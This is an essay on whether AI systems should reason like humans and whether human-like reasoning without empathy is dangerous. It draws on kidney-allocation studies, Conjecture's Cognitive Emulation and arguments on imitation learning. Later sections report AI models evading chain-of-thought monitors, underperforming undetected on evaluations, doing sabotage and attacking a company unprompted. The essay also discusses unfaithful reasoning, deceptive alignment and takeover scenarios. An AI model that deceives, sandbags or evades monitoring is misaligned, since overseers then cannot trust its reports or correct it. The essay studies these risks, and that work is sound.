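# Whether AI systems should mimic human cognition, and whether human-like reasoning without empathy is dangerous

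## What it means for an AI to be human-like, and what empathy is

Human-like AI resembles people in how it reaches a result or in what motivates it. Researchers have wanted to build such systems since the field began, partly to understand the human mind and partly because people find it easier to work with something that thinks as they do. Others think the human mind is a poor model for AI, or an unnecessary one. Much of the disagreement depends on which part of a person the builder wants to copy.

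### Four things a kidney allocator could copy

There are fewer donor kidneys than patients who need them, so someone has to decide who gets one. This decision is a convenient test case because researchers have studied in unusual detail how ordinary people and machines make it.

The United States already uses a formula to help allocate some donor kidneys. *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025), published by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration, explains how it works. The formula calculates a raw score from an adult patient's age, years on dialysis (the treatment that does the work of failed kidneys), diabetes status and any earlier organ transplant. For a patient without diabetes, for example, every year of age over 25 adds 0.047. Patients whose scores fall in the best fifth get priority for the fifth of kidneys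 expected to last longest. The other four fifths of kidneys are allocated without the score, using points for waiting time, tissue match and other factors.

Statisticians derived the weights from records of how long earlier recipients lived, not from what doctors or the public would have chosen, and the results can look odd to people. In HRSA's worked examples, a 52-year-old without diabetes who has not yet started dialysis qualifies for priority, while a 22-year-old with diabetes, two earlier transplants and nearly seven years of dialysis does not.

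If a hospital instead wanted a system modelled on people, the system could copy their decisions, reasoning steps, limits and biases, or motives.

Decisions are the easiest of these to copy. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked language models from 2024 and 2025 (programs that generate text, like the one behind ChatGPT) to choose between pairs of invented patients. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient had the stronger case on every count, but differed from them when considerations conflicted. For example, the models often decided by criminal record alone, while people weighed it against dependent children. The researchers then trained four smaller models further on 3,960 choices by 132 people. This raised the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices between two patients from 54–58%, little better than chance, to 69–77%. A decision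 tree, which is a flow chart of simple tests, reached about 78% when fitted to the same data. A flow chart therefore matched people about as well as a network with some 14 billion adjustable numbers, and the two probably did not both follow the steps that people take.

Those steps are partly known. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty Americans as they reasoned about who should get a kidney. Some gave each patient points and added them up, while others let a single feature decide. Many ignored differences that seemed too small to matter, and a few cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Comparing one child losing a parent with two, one of these few said the suffering is "enormous in both situations".

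The usual mathematical model of such choices cannot represent that last habit. It assumes that

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = Σ β_F (A_F − B_F),

where A_F and B_F are the two patients' values on a feature F, such as the number of children, and β_F is the weight that the decision-maker gives to that feature. Under this rule a second child shifts the odds exactly as much as a first. For someone who only asks whether there are children, the first child matters and the second does not, and no choice of weight will reproduce that. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, therefore built a model with two stages. It first learns an "editing rule" for each feature, which may collapse a number to yes or no, flatten it, or ignore it. It then combines the edited features, by a simple tally or by a weighted formula like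 the one above. They report accuracy equal to or better than that of earlier models. A good fit does not prove that people think this way, and Cousins and colleagues claim only that their models are realistic candidates.

People also make these choices inconsistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 404 people who took part in at least three sessions. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair around 6–20% of the time, more often when the pair involved many trade-offs. Some of these changes come from reconsideration, and others from tiredness or inattention. A builder who copies all the decisions will also copy the lapses, which are hard to distinguish from real changes of mind using only a record of choices.

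AI models can learn to hesitate, as people do, without learning when people hesitate. When Dickerson and colleagues allowed a coin flip as a third answer, people often chose it, but the original models hardly ever did. After further training on human answers, the models chose it more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were on cases where people had not hesitated, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where people had.

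An AI could also be human-like in its motives. One person whom Keswani and colleagues interviewed chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Nothing in the survival formula or the decision tree corresponds to that reaction. A system could reproduce this person's choices, shortcuts and mistakes when tired without caring whether either patient lives. Conversely, a machine that did aim at the patients' good might pursue it through a survival formula that no human would work through in their head.

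### Human-like and human-level

A human-like AI resembles people in how it reasons, whereas a human-level AI only has to match the quality of their results. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with mathematics. A program that solves problems correctly by methods foreign to people is human-level but not human-like. One that makes the kinds of mistakes people make, and is unsure where they are unsure, may be human-like even if it scores lower.

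Human-level and human-like performance can even conflict. AI researchers measure progress with benchmarks, standard sets of questions that each have an official answer. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, and their responses agreed with the official answers about 70% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, so a system with a perfect score would disagree with people more often than not. Many such questions, and most choices about who should get a kidney, probably have no correct answer. "Human-level" has a clear meaning when a machine predicts survival after a transplant, because the predictions can be checked. It has no clear meaning when the question is whether a parent should come before someone who has waited longer, though a machine's answer can still be "human-like".

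A machine can also resemble people at one level but not at others. Ying and colleagues borrow three levels from the vision scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. They define human-likeness by behaviour, meaning judgements, error patterns and the spread of answers across a population. That definition suits a benchmark but is too shallow for assessing motives, because two systems that have produced the same outputs so far may have different goals and behave differently later.

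### Empathy, sympathy and the feelings that hold people back

In everyday speech, people use "empathy" to mean several things that can occur separately. For example, a woman might be selling a used car with a failing gearbox to a student who is visibly nervous about spending his savings.

The seller notices that the buyer is nervous and works out that a small discount would calm him. This is cognitive empathy, which means correctly working out what another person thinks or feels. It is equally useful to an honest seller and a cheat. If his nerves also make her uneasy, she has affective empathy, which means that his distress is itself unpleasant to her. That unease need not lead her to confess, because she could also relieve it by cheering him up or by hurrying the sale along so that he leaves.

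Sympathy, which psychologists often call empathic concern, is concern for another's good. If she felt it, she would care that he will be stranded at the roadside in a month. She would care even if he were perfectly cheerful, with no distress for her to share, because he knows nothing about the gearbox.

An affective safeguard is a feeling that makes a person hold back from a harmful act. Sympathy might stop a woman from cheating a car buyer, but so might guilt, shame at the thought of her brother hearing about it, or fear of a lawsuit. All of these feelings count as safeguards if they stop her, so the term covers more than empathy. If she feels wretched for the buyer and cheats him anyway, she has affective empathy but no working safeguard. Someone who reads others accurately but feels nothing for them would be very good at swindling them, which is why psychopathy comes up so often in debates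 about AI.

Two participants in Keswani and colleagues' interviews about kidney allocation expected a machine to lack such feelings, but they disagreed about whether that was good. One was glad that a computer could "do the cold math" and spare the human any regret or guilt. The other thought the scariest point would come "as soon as it's no longer empathetic" and no longer recognised that a person's life has value. They may both be right, since they have different feelings in mind. Guilt over a kidney that had to go to somebody is mostly a burden on the person who chose, while concern for the patients is a reason to choose carefully.

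### How a language model comes by its traits

The human traits that a current language model can acquire depend on how developers make it. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and a vast body of text, most of it written by people. The network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The developers repeat this over trillions of words. This is a form of imitation, which means training a system to do what a person would have done in the same situation. Here, the situation is an unfinished text.

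The training text contains people's decisions, explanations and blunders, and the motives they profess or betray. Learning to predict this text puts fairly direct pressure on a network to develop cognitive empathy, because it is hard to predict what a frightened character will say without registering in some way that he is frightened. Training does not score the network on being moved by his fear. Something that works like concern could still form if it helped the network predict people who feel concern, but so could something that works like malice, since the text contains malice too.

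Developers then continue the training on examples of the answers they want. In the kidney training by Dickerson and colleagues, for example, the model read a description of two patients and learned to predict the human choice. Such examples teach the model people's decisions, but they teach the reasoning only to the extent that someone has spelled it out.

Developers next train the language model on feedback. People compare two answers and mark the better one. In the common version of the method, a second model learns to predict their marks, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also describe a variant in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles. The model picks up whatever the raters or the principles favour, including the raters' prejudices. Raters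 see only the words, so they give an answer that sounds kind the same mark whatever produced it.

Developers also reward models for results that a computer can check without human judgement, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. This reinforces whatever steps led to the result, whether or not a person would have taken them. It pushes models towards human-level performance and beyond, and any likeness to people that remains comes from the earlier stages of training.

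Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result can read much like a person thinking. This resemblance is weak evidence that the model reasons as a person does. Keswani and colleagues point to research in which the written steps often did not match the computation that produced the answer.

The reward function is the rule that scores outcomes or actions during learning, and so shapes the goals a system develops. A kidney allocator that earned a point for each year a transplanted kidney kept working would learn to favour patients with long lives ahead of them. One that earned points for a hospital committee's approval would learn to win that approval, and making an awkward choice look good might work as well as choosing wisely. A system's goals can also differ from what the rule was meant to reward, because learning strengthens whatever happened to score well.

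### Two questions

Should AI be human-like? And does human-like reasoning without concern for others pose a danger beyond that of any capable system with bad aims? Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Someone might want machines to copy human reasoning and think the lack of sympathy harmless in a tool that only ranks patients. Another person might fear human-like reasoning without sympathy so much that they would prefer machines that are nothing like humans.

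Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should reach judgements the way its user would, which they call cognitive alignment. A survey of theirs that covered kidney allocation suggests that many users want this. Some researchers would also keep machines within human limits. Advocates of imitation expect a system that does what a person would have done to stay roughly within the range of human conduct. Work on brain-like AGI instead concerns a hypothetical general AI that is human-like because it learns by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain, with a reward function chosen by its programmers.

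Some people fear that a machine might copy human reasoning and human failings without the feelings that restrain most people. One proposed remedy is to build sympathy and pride into the reward function. Critics of making AI human-like think people are too flawed to serve as a model for something more powerful than they are. Others hold that an AI can be safe without human-like motives if it is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, retrain it or shut it down even when its aims differ from theirs.

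## The case for machines that reason in human ways and within human limits

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system choose who receives a donor kidney, and a doctor on the transplant committee notices that it chose a younger man over a mother of two. If the system reasons roughly as the doctor does, she can guess the reason, perhaps a record of missed dialysis appointments. She can check whether the record is right, and if she thinks missed appointments count for too much, she knows which rule to change. If the system instead combines several hundred measurements in ways that no doctor would, she may only be able to accept or reject its answer, even with an accurate printout of the calculation.

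The best argument for machines that reason like people is that their mistakes would be easier to predict. No committee can review every decision, so it has to predict where the system will go wrong and look there. People have a lifetime's practice in predicting one another's mistakes. Hospitals have second opinions and appeals because tired doctors overlook things and some doctors favour patients who remind them of themselves. Those safeguards would suit a machine with the same weaknesses, but one with unfamiliar weaknesses might make an absurd choice that nobody was looking out for, even if it did better on average.

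Evidence supports part of this case. In their 2026 position paper, Keswani and colleagues cite neuroscience research suggesting that people interpret others' thinking by comparing it with their own, and that setting their own perspective aside takes effort. They also cite a review that found researchers had tested fewer than 1% of methods for explaining AI decisions to see whether people understand the explanations. In the tests that exist, even experts often misread the explanations. Dermatologists who used an AI designed to follow clinicians' approach to diagnosing melanoma trusted it more when its explanations overlapped with their own. But Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes an explanation easier to follow.

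Machine reasoning probably doesn't have to resemble human reasoning completely. In one study, military medics were willing to hand triage decisions to a colleague who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were often unwilling to hand the decision to a colleague who put members of his own group first.

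### What people want from an AI that decides for them

Keswani and colleagues knew of no earlier study that simply asked people whether they want AI to think like them, so they ran one. They recruited 150 people in the United States online and excluded eight who had finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants first read about three imaginary AIs:

- A process-hidden AI cannot accurately tell the user how it reached its decision.
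- A machine-reasoning AI reports its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning can feel foreign and differs greatly from the user's own.
- A human-reasoning AI also reports its reasoning accurately, and its designers intended that reasoning to mirror "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

The researchers asked participants to assume that all three were equally accurate. Under that assumption, 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the human-reasoning AI. This is a weak test, since one imagined situation was enough. Their examples ranged from proving theorems and grading students to "situations requiring human feelings such as empathy, compassion, and romance". The description of the human-reasoning AI didn't mention feelings, so at least one participant had assumed it had them.

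Participants then chose between the AIs for sixteen specific tasks. A statistically significant majority preferred the human-reasoning AI for five of them, including advice on a moral dilemma, the allocation of scarce medical resources, eligibility for bail and the choice of military targets. Participants leaned towards the machine-reasoning AI for fixing a software error, judging the risk of an investment and flagging card fraud. Many had no preference about which AI forecast the weather or scheduled meetings, and the process-hidden AI was comparatively popular for those tasks. Roughly, people wanted human reasoning for questions about what ought to happen, and cared less about it when someone could later check the answer.

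The survey looked more closely at kidney allocation and at self-driving cars facing an unavoidable crash. More than a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide much as they would themselves with enough time and information, and another quarter called it very desirable. When participants ranked six possible systems, an understandable human-reasoning AI that they could modify came first. The same AI without the option to modify it came second, ahead of a machine-reasoning AI that was equally understandable and modifiable. People seem to value human-like reasoning for more than the understanding and control it might bring.

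Another part of the survey points the other way. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities would increase their trust in an AI, first for low-stakes tasks and then for high-stakes ones. With higher stakes, the average rating rose by 0.80 for a clear explanation, 0.76 for correcting the user's own biases, 0.65 for accuracy, and 0.55 for being adjustable, but by only 0.37 for making the decision the user would make. The wording may also have favored the human-reasoning AI, because few people would choose something "foreign" over a "thoughtful, informed person".

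All of this measures preference and provides little evidence about safety. The survey stipulated that the AIs were equally accurate and that two of them gave truthful explanations, but these are the things a hospital would most need to check. Researchers could test safety by planting errors in a system that reasons like a human and one that reasons like a machine, then counting how many errors doctors caught in each. Doctors might catch fewer in the human-like system, because a doctor who recognises her own reasoning may accept a mistake she would have made herself. Keswani and colleagues also cite a finding that people forgive an AI's errors more readily when they believe it follows ethically sound principles. They accept that an AI with a different approach can sometimes catch what people miss, although they note that the evidence is mixed.

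### Obstacles and opposing views

Keswani and colleagues name two obstacles to building what their participants asked for. First, nobody can verify most AI explanations. A model trained on written principles may cite one in its answer, but no reliable check shows whether that principle influenced the decision. Second, a system can be fully transparent and still reason unlike its user, as the usual weighted formula for kidney choices does.

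It is also unclear which human reasoning a system should copy. Keswani and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who says she values a range of educational backgrounds but strongly favours graduates of elite universities in her choices. They would have the system show her the conflict and ask whether she wants to keep her stated value or her pattern of choices. The system would then copy the reasoning she endorses on reflection. This is more attractive than copying her habits, but it gives up some of the predictability that made human-like reasoning appealing, because her colleagues have had years to learn her habits and have no experience with her revised reasoning.

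Keswani and colleagues also answer four opposing views. One is that neural networks already resemble the brain and so already think like people. They reply that even the best networks work with different abstractions from those in human reasoning. This seems right, since a network could be wired like a brain without reasoning in the same steps. Another view is that trust should depend on how well a system performs, not on how it reaches its decisions. They agree that accuracy is among the most important things and say only that some users in some settings want more. A stronger reply is that performance can't be checked in cases like the kidney allocator, because no later event will show whether the mother of two should have come first.

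Others object that human-like reasoning must make models less accurate. Keswani and colleagues see no reason in principle why it should, and point to the kidney models of Cousins and colleagues, which lost no accuracy. But those models predict what people choose, and reasoning like a person obviously helps with that. It could make a model much less accurate when the task is to beat people, as in chess. The last objection is that nobody can collect enough data to model one individual. Keswani and colleagues would begin with narrow uses and ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. People misreport their reasons, but even a partly wrong explanation can rule out many models that a list of choices would not.

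### Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation*, a February 2023 post by Conjecture, proposes a more ambitious version of the idea. Conjecture, then a young AI safety company in London, wanted to apply human-like reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It hoped to build systems whose abilities people could predict and keep within human range, and which would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The company did not claim to know how to give such systems good values.

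Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, not simulate neurons. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out those steps. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of what happens inside a modern language model. Builders would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was. Similarly, programmers using the language Rust must label any code that skips the usual memory checks.

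Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) describes the design more concretely. Developers would break a job into steps a person might take, write the steps in language users could read and edit, and use small specialised models only where a step needed them. A kidney allocator built this way might have one component that pulls facts from the medical record, another that applies the hospital's rule about dependants, and a third that sends close cases to a doctor. Someone could test each component separately. Conjecture ruled out ever-larger models, autonomous agents and large black boxes. It also ruled out training a whole system end to end, because that produces goals through a process nobody understands. It expected the remaining danger to come mainly from people misusing the system.

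Conjecture's test of success was also that one of these systems should be able to replace a person in any arrangement without much changing how the arrangement behaves. Laws, audits and workplaces already handle human abilities, so they should handle the replacement. One commenter questioned the premise because people have not learned how to build corporations whose leaders behave well.

Conjecture wanted systems that are "as safe as humans" for the same reasons that humans are safe. That aim is in tension with its expectation that builders could largely leave out emotions, values and desires, which it considered inessential to human-like thinking. A footnote in its proposal lists emotional constraints among the human limits that existing laws take for granted. If guilt and sympathy are part of why people are tolerably safe, a reasoner without them would fail Conjecture's replacement test.

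Three readers raised other problems in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (March 2023). They asked whether understanding a system today would reveal what it could do tomorrow. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they wrote, would know what the child can do now but not what she will be able to do at thirty. This is a serious problem for any system that keeps learning, but much less so for one whose steps stay fixed until a person edits them. The readers also doubted Conjecture's claim that people are easy to redirect to new goals. An employer can change what a worker does by changing his pay, but the worker's own aims stay much the same. Finally, they asked whether the approach could compete with systems that use Magic without limit, or whether governments would have to ban those systems. Conjecture replied that it planned to publish a follow-up post within a couple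 of weeks, but a later commenter was still asking about it.

Speed is harder to deal with. *A couple of questions about Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation* (April 2023) points out that a system that writes in seconds what would take a person hours no longer has human abilities, however human each step may be. Institutions depend on human slowness in ways nobody planned. The post gives the example of protests under an authoritarian government, where the police can often suppress dissent because protesters need time to find one another and organise. Systems that coordinated in seconds would change that balance, for better or worse. The transplant committee faces a similar problem, because it can follow each of the allocator's steps but cannot follow ten thousand cases in an afternoon.

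Conjecture later postponed Cognitive Emulation. Its December 2024 roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, places Cognitive Emulation last of five phases, after a platform for running small AI programs and a new programming language. Conjecture wrote that it had already done a fair amount of work on this phase, but it introduced the phase as speculation and did not present a finished system.

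The roadmap also gives an example of what can go wrong. In the Voyager system, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, plays the computer game Minecraft by writing short programs and saving them for reuse. A person can read every program. The early ones do sensible things such as making a chest, but many later ones are clumsy special cases, including one for catching exactly five fish safely and a second version of another for mining five lumps of coal. A system can be hard to follow even when each step is readable, and emulating serious human work would take far more steps than playing Minecraft.

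According to Wikipedia's article on Connor Leahy, the Conjecture co-founder led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI. Conjecture's programme never got far enough to show whether the idea works. Its most persuasive critics objected that Conjecture had not explained how to build a system of bounded, readable steps that could do the work of the systems it was meant to replace, not that such a system would be unsafe.

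### Copying human limits on purpose

If an AI that reasons like a human but at machine speed escapes human limits, its builders could put the limits back. "Artificial stupidity" already had harmless uses. Video-game designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot, and chatbot builders add typing errors so that the program seems human. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed using it to keep a general AI at or below the level of an average person, but they did not run any experiments.

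Some of their limits concern hardware. Human working memory holds about seven items, so the machine's should be similarly short. People take longer to decide when there is more to decide between, a regularity called Hick's law:

T = a + bH, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

T is the time a choice takes, a and b are constants, and pᵢ is the probability of option i. With equally likely options, H is 2 for four options and 4 for sixteen, so the part of the time that depends on the options doubles. Trazzi and Yampolskiy would slow the machine in the same way. They would also cap its long-term storage, and they call anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe because the text of Wikipedia would nearly fit.

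The storage cap has not held up, because storage turned out to be a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. The larger kidney model trained by Dickerson and colleagues has about 14 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 28 gigabytes at two bytes each, yet it was poor at predicting when people would hesitate between two patients.

Speed limits are more promising, because they give people time to step in whatever the machine's goals are. A hospital could not delay every kidney allocation, since donated kidneys do not keep for long, but it could make the system wait a week before any change to its own rules took effect. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also want to prevent the machine from rewriting its code, buying computing power or erasing its logs. These restrictions too would help against a system with bad aims, if it could not get around them. Keeping honest logs is hardly a human limit, though,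 since people often tamper with records, so that restriction is useful for the help it gives the people in charge rather than for any resemblance to human weakness.

The other half of the proposal is to copy human biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Trazzi and Yampolskiy list fourteen and give a reason for each. Most of these look much weaker than the limits on speed and self-modification, because they make a system safer only if something else is already in order:

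- The planning fallacy is people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy hope that it would stop a machine from successfully planning a takeover. But people with this bias start projects they cannot finish, and a failed takeover can do great harm. The bias would also spoil every useful plan.
- Confirmation bias would lead the machine to find reasons for its belief that helping people is worthwhile. It would do the same for any mistaken belief that the machine began with. Conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, has the same fault, and both would make the machine harder to correct.
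- Courtesy bias would make it avoid giving offence. A doctor who asked whether her allocation rule was unfair would then get a polite answer when she needed a true one.
- The spotlight effect is the tendency to overestimate how many people are watching. It might make the machine behave equally well without supervision, but only until it learned the truth. Actually watching it would be more reliable.

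Omission bias and status quo bias, which favour doing nothing, are the best biases on the list. A system that leans towards inaction will cause fewer sudden disasters. But if a kidney allocator does nothing, a kidney goes to waste and a patient stays on dialysis. Requiring the system to stop and ask a doctor when it is unsure would bring most of the benefit without distorting the rest of its judgement.

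Part of the safety argument is also weak. Trazzi and Yampolskiy reason that a machine of merely human intelligence could not talk people into removing its restrictions because it would lack superhuman powers of persuasion, but human con artists deceive people without such powers. Trazzi and Yampolskiy openly acknowledge other weaknesses, including that the proposal assumes the first AGI will be a network that emulates the brain, that heavy limits might make general intelligence impossible, and that the design would not help make a more-than-human system safe. A company that limited its own system would also need a way to stop competitors from selling an unlimited one.

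### Whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

The whole case for human-like reasoning depends on people being able to see how the system reasons. A language model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, is an unreliable guide to this. A model could favour one patient because the other has a criminal record, but write a sensible explanation based on medical outlook. Barez and colleagues (2025), quoted by Keswani and colleagues, call such steps "frequently unfaithful". A human-like style makes this worse, because a doctor would question a bizarre explanation but may accept a false one that sounds familiar.

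Written reasoning can still be useful when it is incomplete. If a model plans to cheat and writes the plan down, someone reading along can stop it, even if the text leaves out much of what led to the plan. AI companies rely on this practice, called chain-of-thought monitoring. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The policy expert Peter Wildeford noted that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*).

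This kind of access may not last. A 2025 paper signed by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes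 "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

OpenAI noted that most of these results came from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and concluded from this that the model could probably evade monitoring mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. Astra also behaved better than its predecessor in other tests. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. So a model can become better behaved and harder to check at the same time. This makes it hard to tell whether the good behaviour is genuine, since a model that had only learned to hide its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags.

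A further problem is that some of Astra's reasoning is not in words. Kahn explains that part of the model uses a "looped Transformer", which passes information through the same block several times before producing any text, and each pass does some of the reasoning. Studies have found that such designs can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so other companies have a strong reason to adopt them. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra itself than about a precedent that competitors would take further. OpenAI's overview does not explain why monitorability dropped, so it is too early to blame the loops.

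The doctor on the transplant committee can still test an explanation without trusting it. If the system's stated reason for passing over the mother is missed appointments, the doctor can delete them from the record and run the case again. If the choice stays the same, the explanation was false or incomplete. A different choice would show that the appointments did matter, although the explanation may still have left out another factor.

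She would have more reason to trust a system whose readable steps are the computation itself. In the kidney models of Cousins and colleagues, the editing rules produce the decision, so changing a rule changes how the model decides. But these models compare two invented patients on a handful of features. Nobody can yet show that the same is true of a language model that reads a whole medical history and explains its choice as a colleague would.

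## Copying human behaviour or the human brain

A developer who cannot write down how a good doctor reasons could try to copy the doctor instead. Suppose the doctor on the transplant committee would refuse money from a rich patient's family. A system that faithfully copied her behaviour would refuse it too, and nobody would need to know whether she was restrained by sympathy, pride or fear of losing her licence. On this argument, a faithful copy is about as safe as the person, because it copies her restraints as well as her reasoning. Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, by contrast, would have required its builders to specify each step of human thought.

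Even a perfect copy of a person might lose some of the person's restraints, because those depend on circumstances. For example, a woman selling a used car may decide not to take advantage of the buyer because her brother might hear about it. A copy of her that sells ten thousand cars a day would lack that restraint, since it has no family.

### The copycat agent

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses the simplest version of this idea in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. It would not plan to take over the world unless its user would, and its developers would not have to list the disasters they wanted to avoid.

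Christiano rejects several objections. One is that a person is never in a machine's situation. He replies that we can imagine the user operating the machine by remote control. The user may know things that the machine's sensors miss, but the machine can still predict the user as well as its sensors allow.

Another objection is that people are bad at some of the jobs we want machines to do, such as moving a robot's joints one by one. Christiano suggests copying a person who has help from an AI. One system could handle basic movements while the person combines them to complete a task, and a second system could learn from the pair. However, the pair would be no safer than the AI helping the person.

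Solving a problem by predicting how a person would solve it also seems roundabout. Christiano answers that a predictor can use any tool that helps. For example, it can run a planning algorithm to guess which plan someone will choose.

The objection he thinks succeeds is that machines can rarely copy people exactly, and the closest imperfect copy may be a bad one. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. A robot rewarded for matching the person will knock the pile over on every trial, because that matches 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

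A more sophisticated measure of likeness gives the same answer. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(R‖H) = Σ R(x) ln [R(x) / H(x)],

where R(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that the robot and the human do x. A robot that always fails scores ln(1/0.05), or about 3. Any chance of slow stacking makes the divergence infinite, because the person never does it. Yet slow stacking is what everyone wants from the robot. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would do, and that we should not even want one.

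This problem is less severe for language models, which can produce any text that a person could type. Their training also uses the divergence in the other direction, penalising a model for giving low probability to what the person actually did, so a model that predicted only failures would score very badly. But a model can still learn the easy part of a behaviour and miss the hard part. The kidney models of Dickerson and colleagues learned to ask for coin flips, but mostly in cases where people had not hesitated. Similarly, the doctor may refuse a "consulting fee" because she sees that it is a bribe, but a copy that fails to detect the bribe will accept the fee, as she accepts ordinary ones.

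Christiano's fallback is to have the machine maximise an objective. It could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or try to score well with raters who judge how closely it reproduces the intended behaviour. He calls this approach sensible but still wants to fix direct imitation, because maximising has its own problems.

### Whether an imitator could cause human extinction

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept everyone's death if they had such control. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate well.

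The argument assumes that training rewards a system for resembling people rather than for succeeding at a task, and that the system is capable enough to achieve that resemblance. Some mathematical work supports the second assumption. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the first finite limits on an imitator's errors in a world that never resets, where a mistake can have lasting effects. A trained neural network may not stay within such limits.

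An imitator could also match people almost everywhere and still differ from them in one disastrous case. Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that this would happen, most of which imagine that some part of the imitator develops aims of its own:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that good prediction requires choices about what to think about. The part that makes those choices has a goal, accurate prediction, and might seize the world's resources to achieve it. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever seen its choices affect a calculation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else.
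- Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan rather lazily, and that a plan computed inside a simulation does nothing until something carries it out.
- David Krueger suggested that "achieve X as well as possible" may be a simpler explanation of what people do than "achieve X as a person would". But the training data are full of people who fell short of the best possible result, and a system clever enough to take over the world should notice.
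- Gwern Branwen imagined a model that concludes it is in a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter point out that a human author does not know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author would describe a takeover without a plan that worked.
- Christiano raised the possibility that a predictor might come to believe that distant intelligent beings are broadcasting its data. It would then repeat any well-timed "mistake" the beings had inserted to serve their own interests. Cohen and Hutter think a good predictor would prefer a shorter explanation without the beings.
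- Evan Hubinger and colleagues described deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own goal behaves well during training so that training leaves the goal alone. Cohen and Hutter answer that the scheming part of an imitator would have only one useful job during training, which is to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. Training would tend to replace it with something that always approves. They do not call this a knockdown argument, and they note that some network designs complicate it.

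The replies to Krueger and Branwen are convincing. The replies about hidden planners are less convincing, because they depend on which theory of the world would be simplest for a future system, and nobody can measure that yet. A language model's training text includes a great deal about computers and how developers train language models. Cohen and Hutter say that knowing such facts is different from modelling how one's own choices change the world, and that adding this makes the theory much more complex. They are right that it is an addition, but it is hard to judge how much complexity it adds.

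A simpler objection is that although no human has ever taken over the world, none has had the means to do so. An imitator running as a million fast copies might have them, and its training data would contain no example of what to do with them. The argument would then depend on the claim that very few people would accept extinction. That claim is plausible, but it doesn't cover the case of a copy that takes control and rules cruelly. One commenter on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people may not be safe in extreme circumstances, and that imitations of them would not be either. However, an imitator that stays near human ability may never gain such power.

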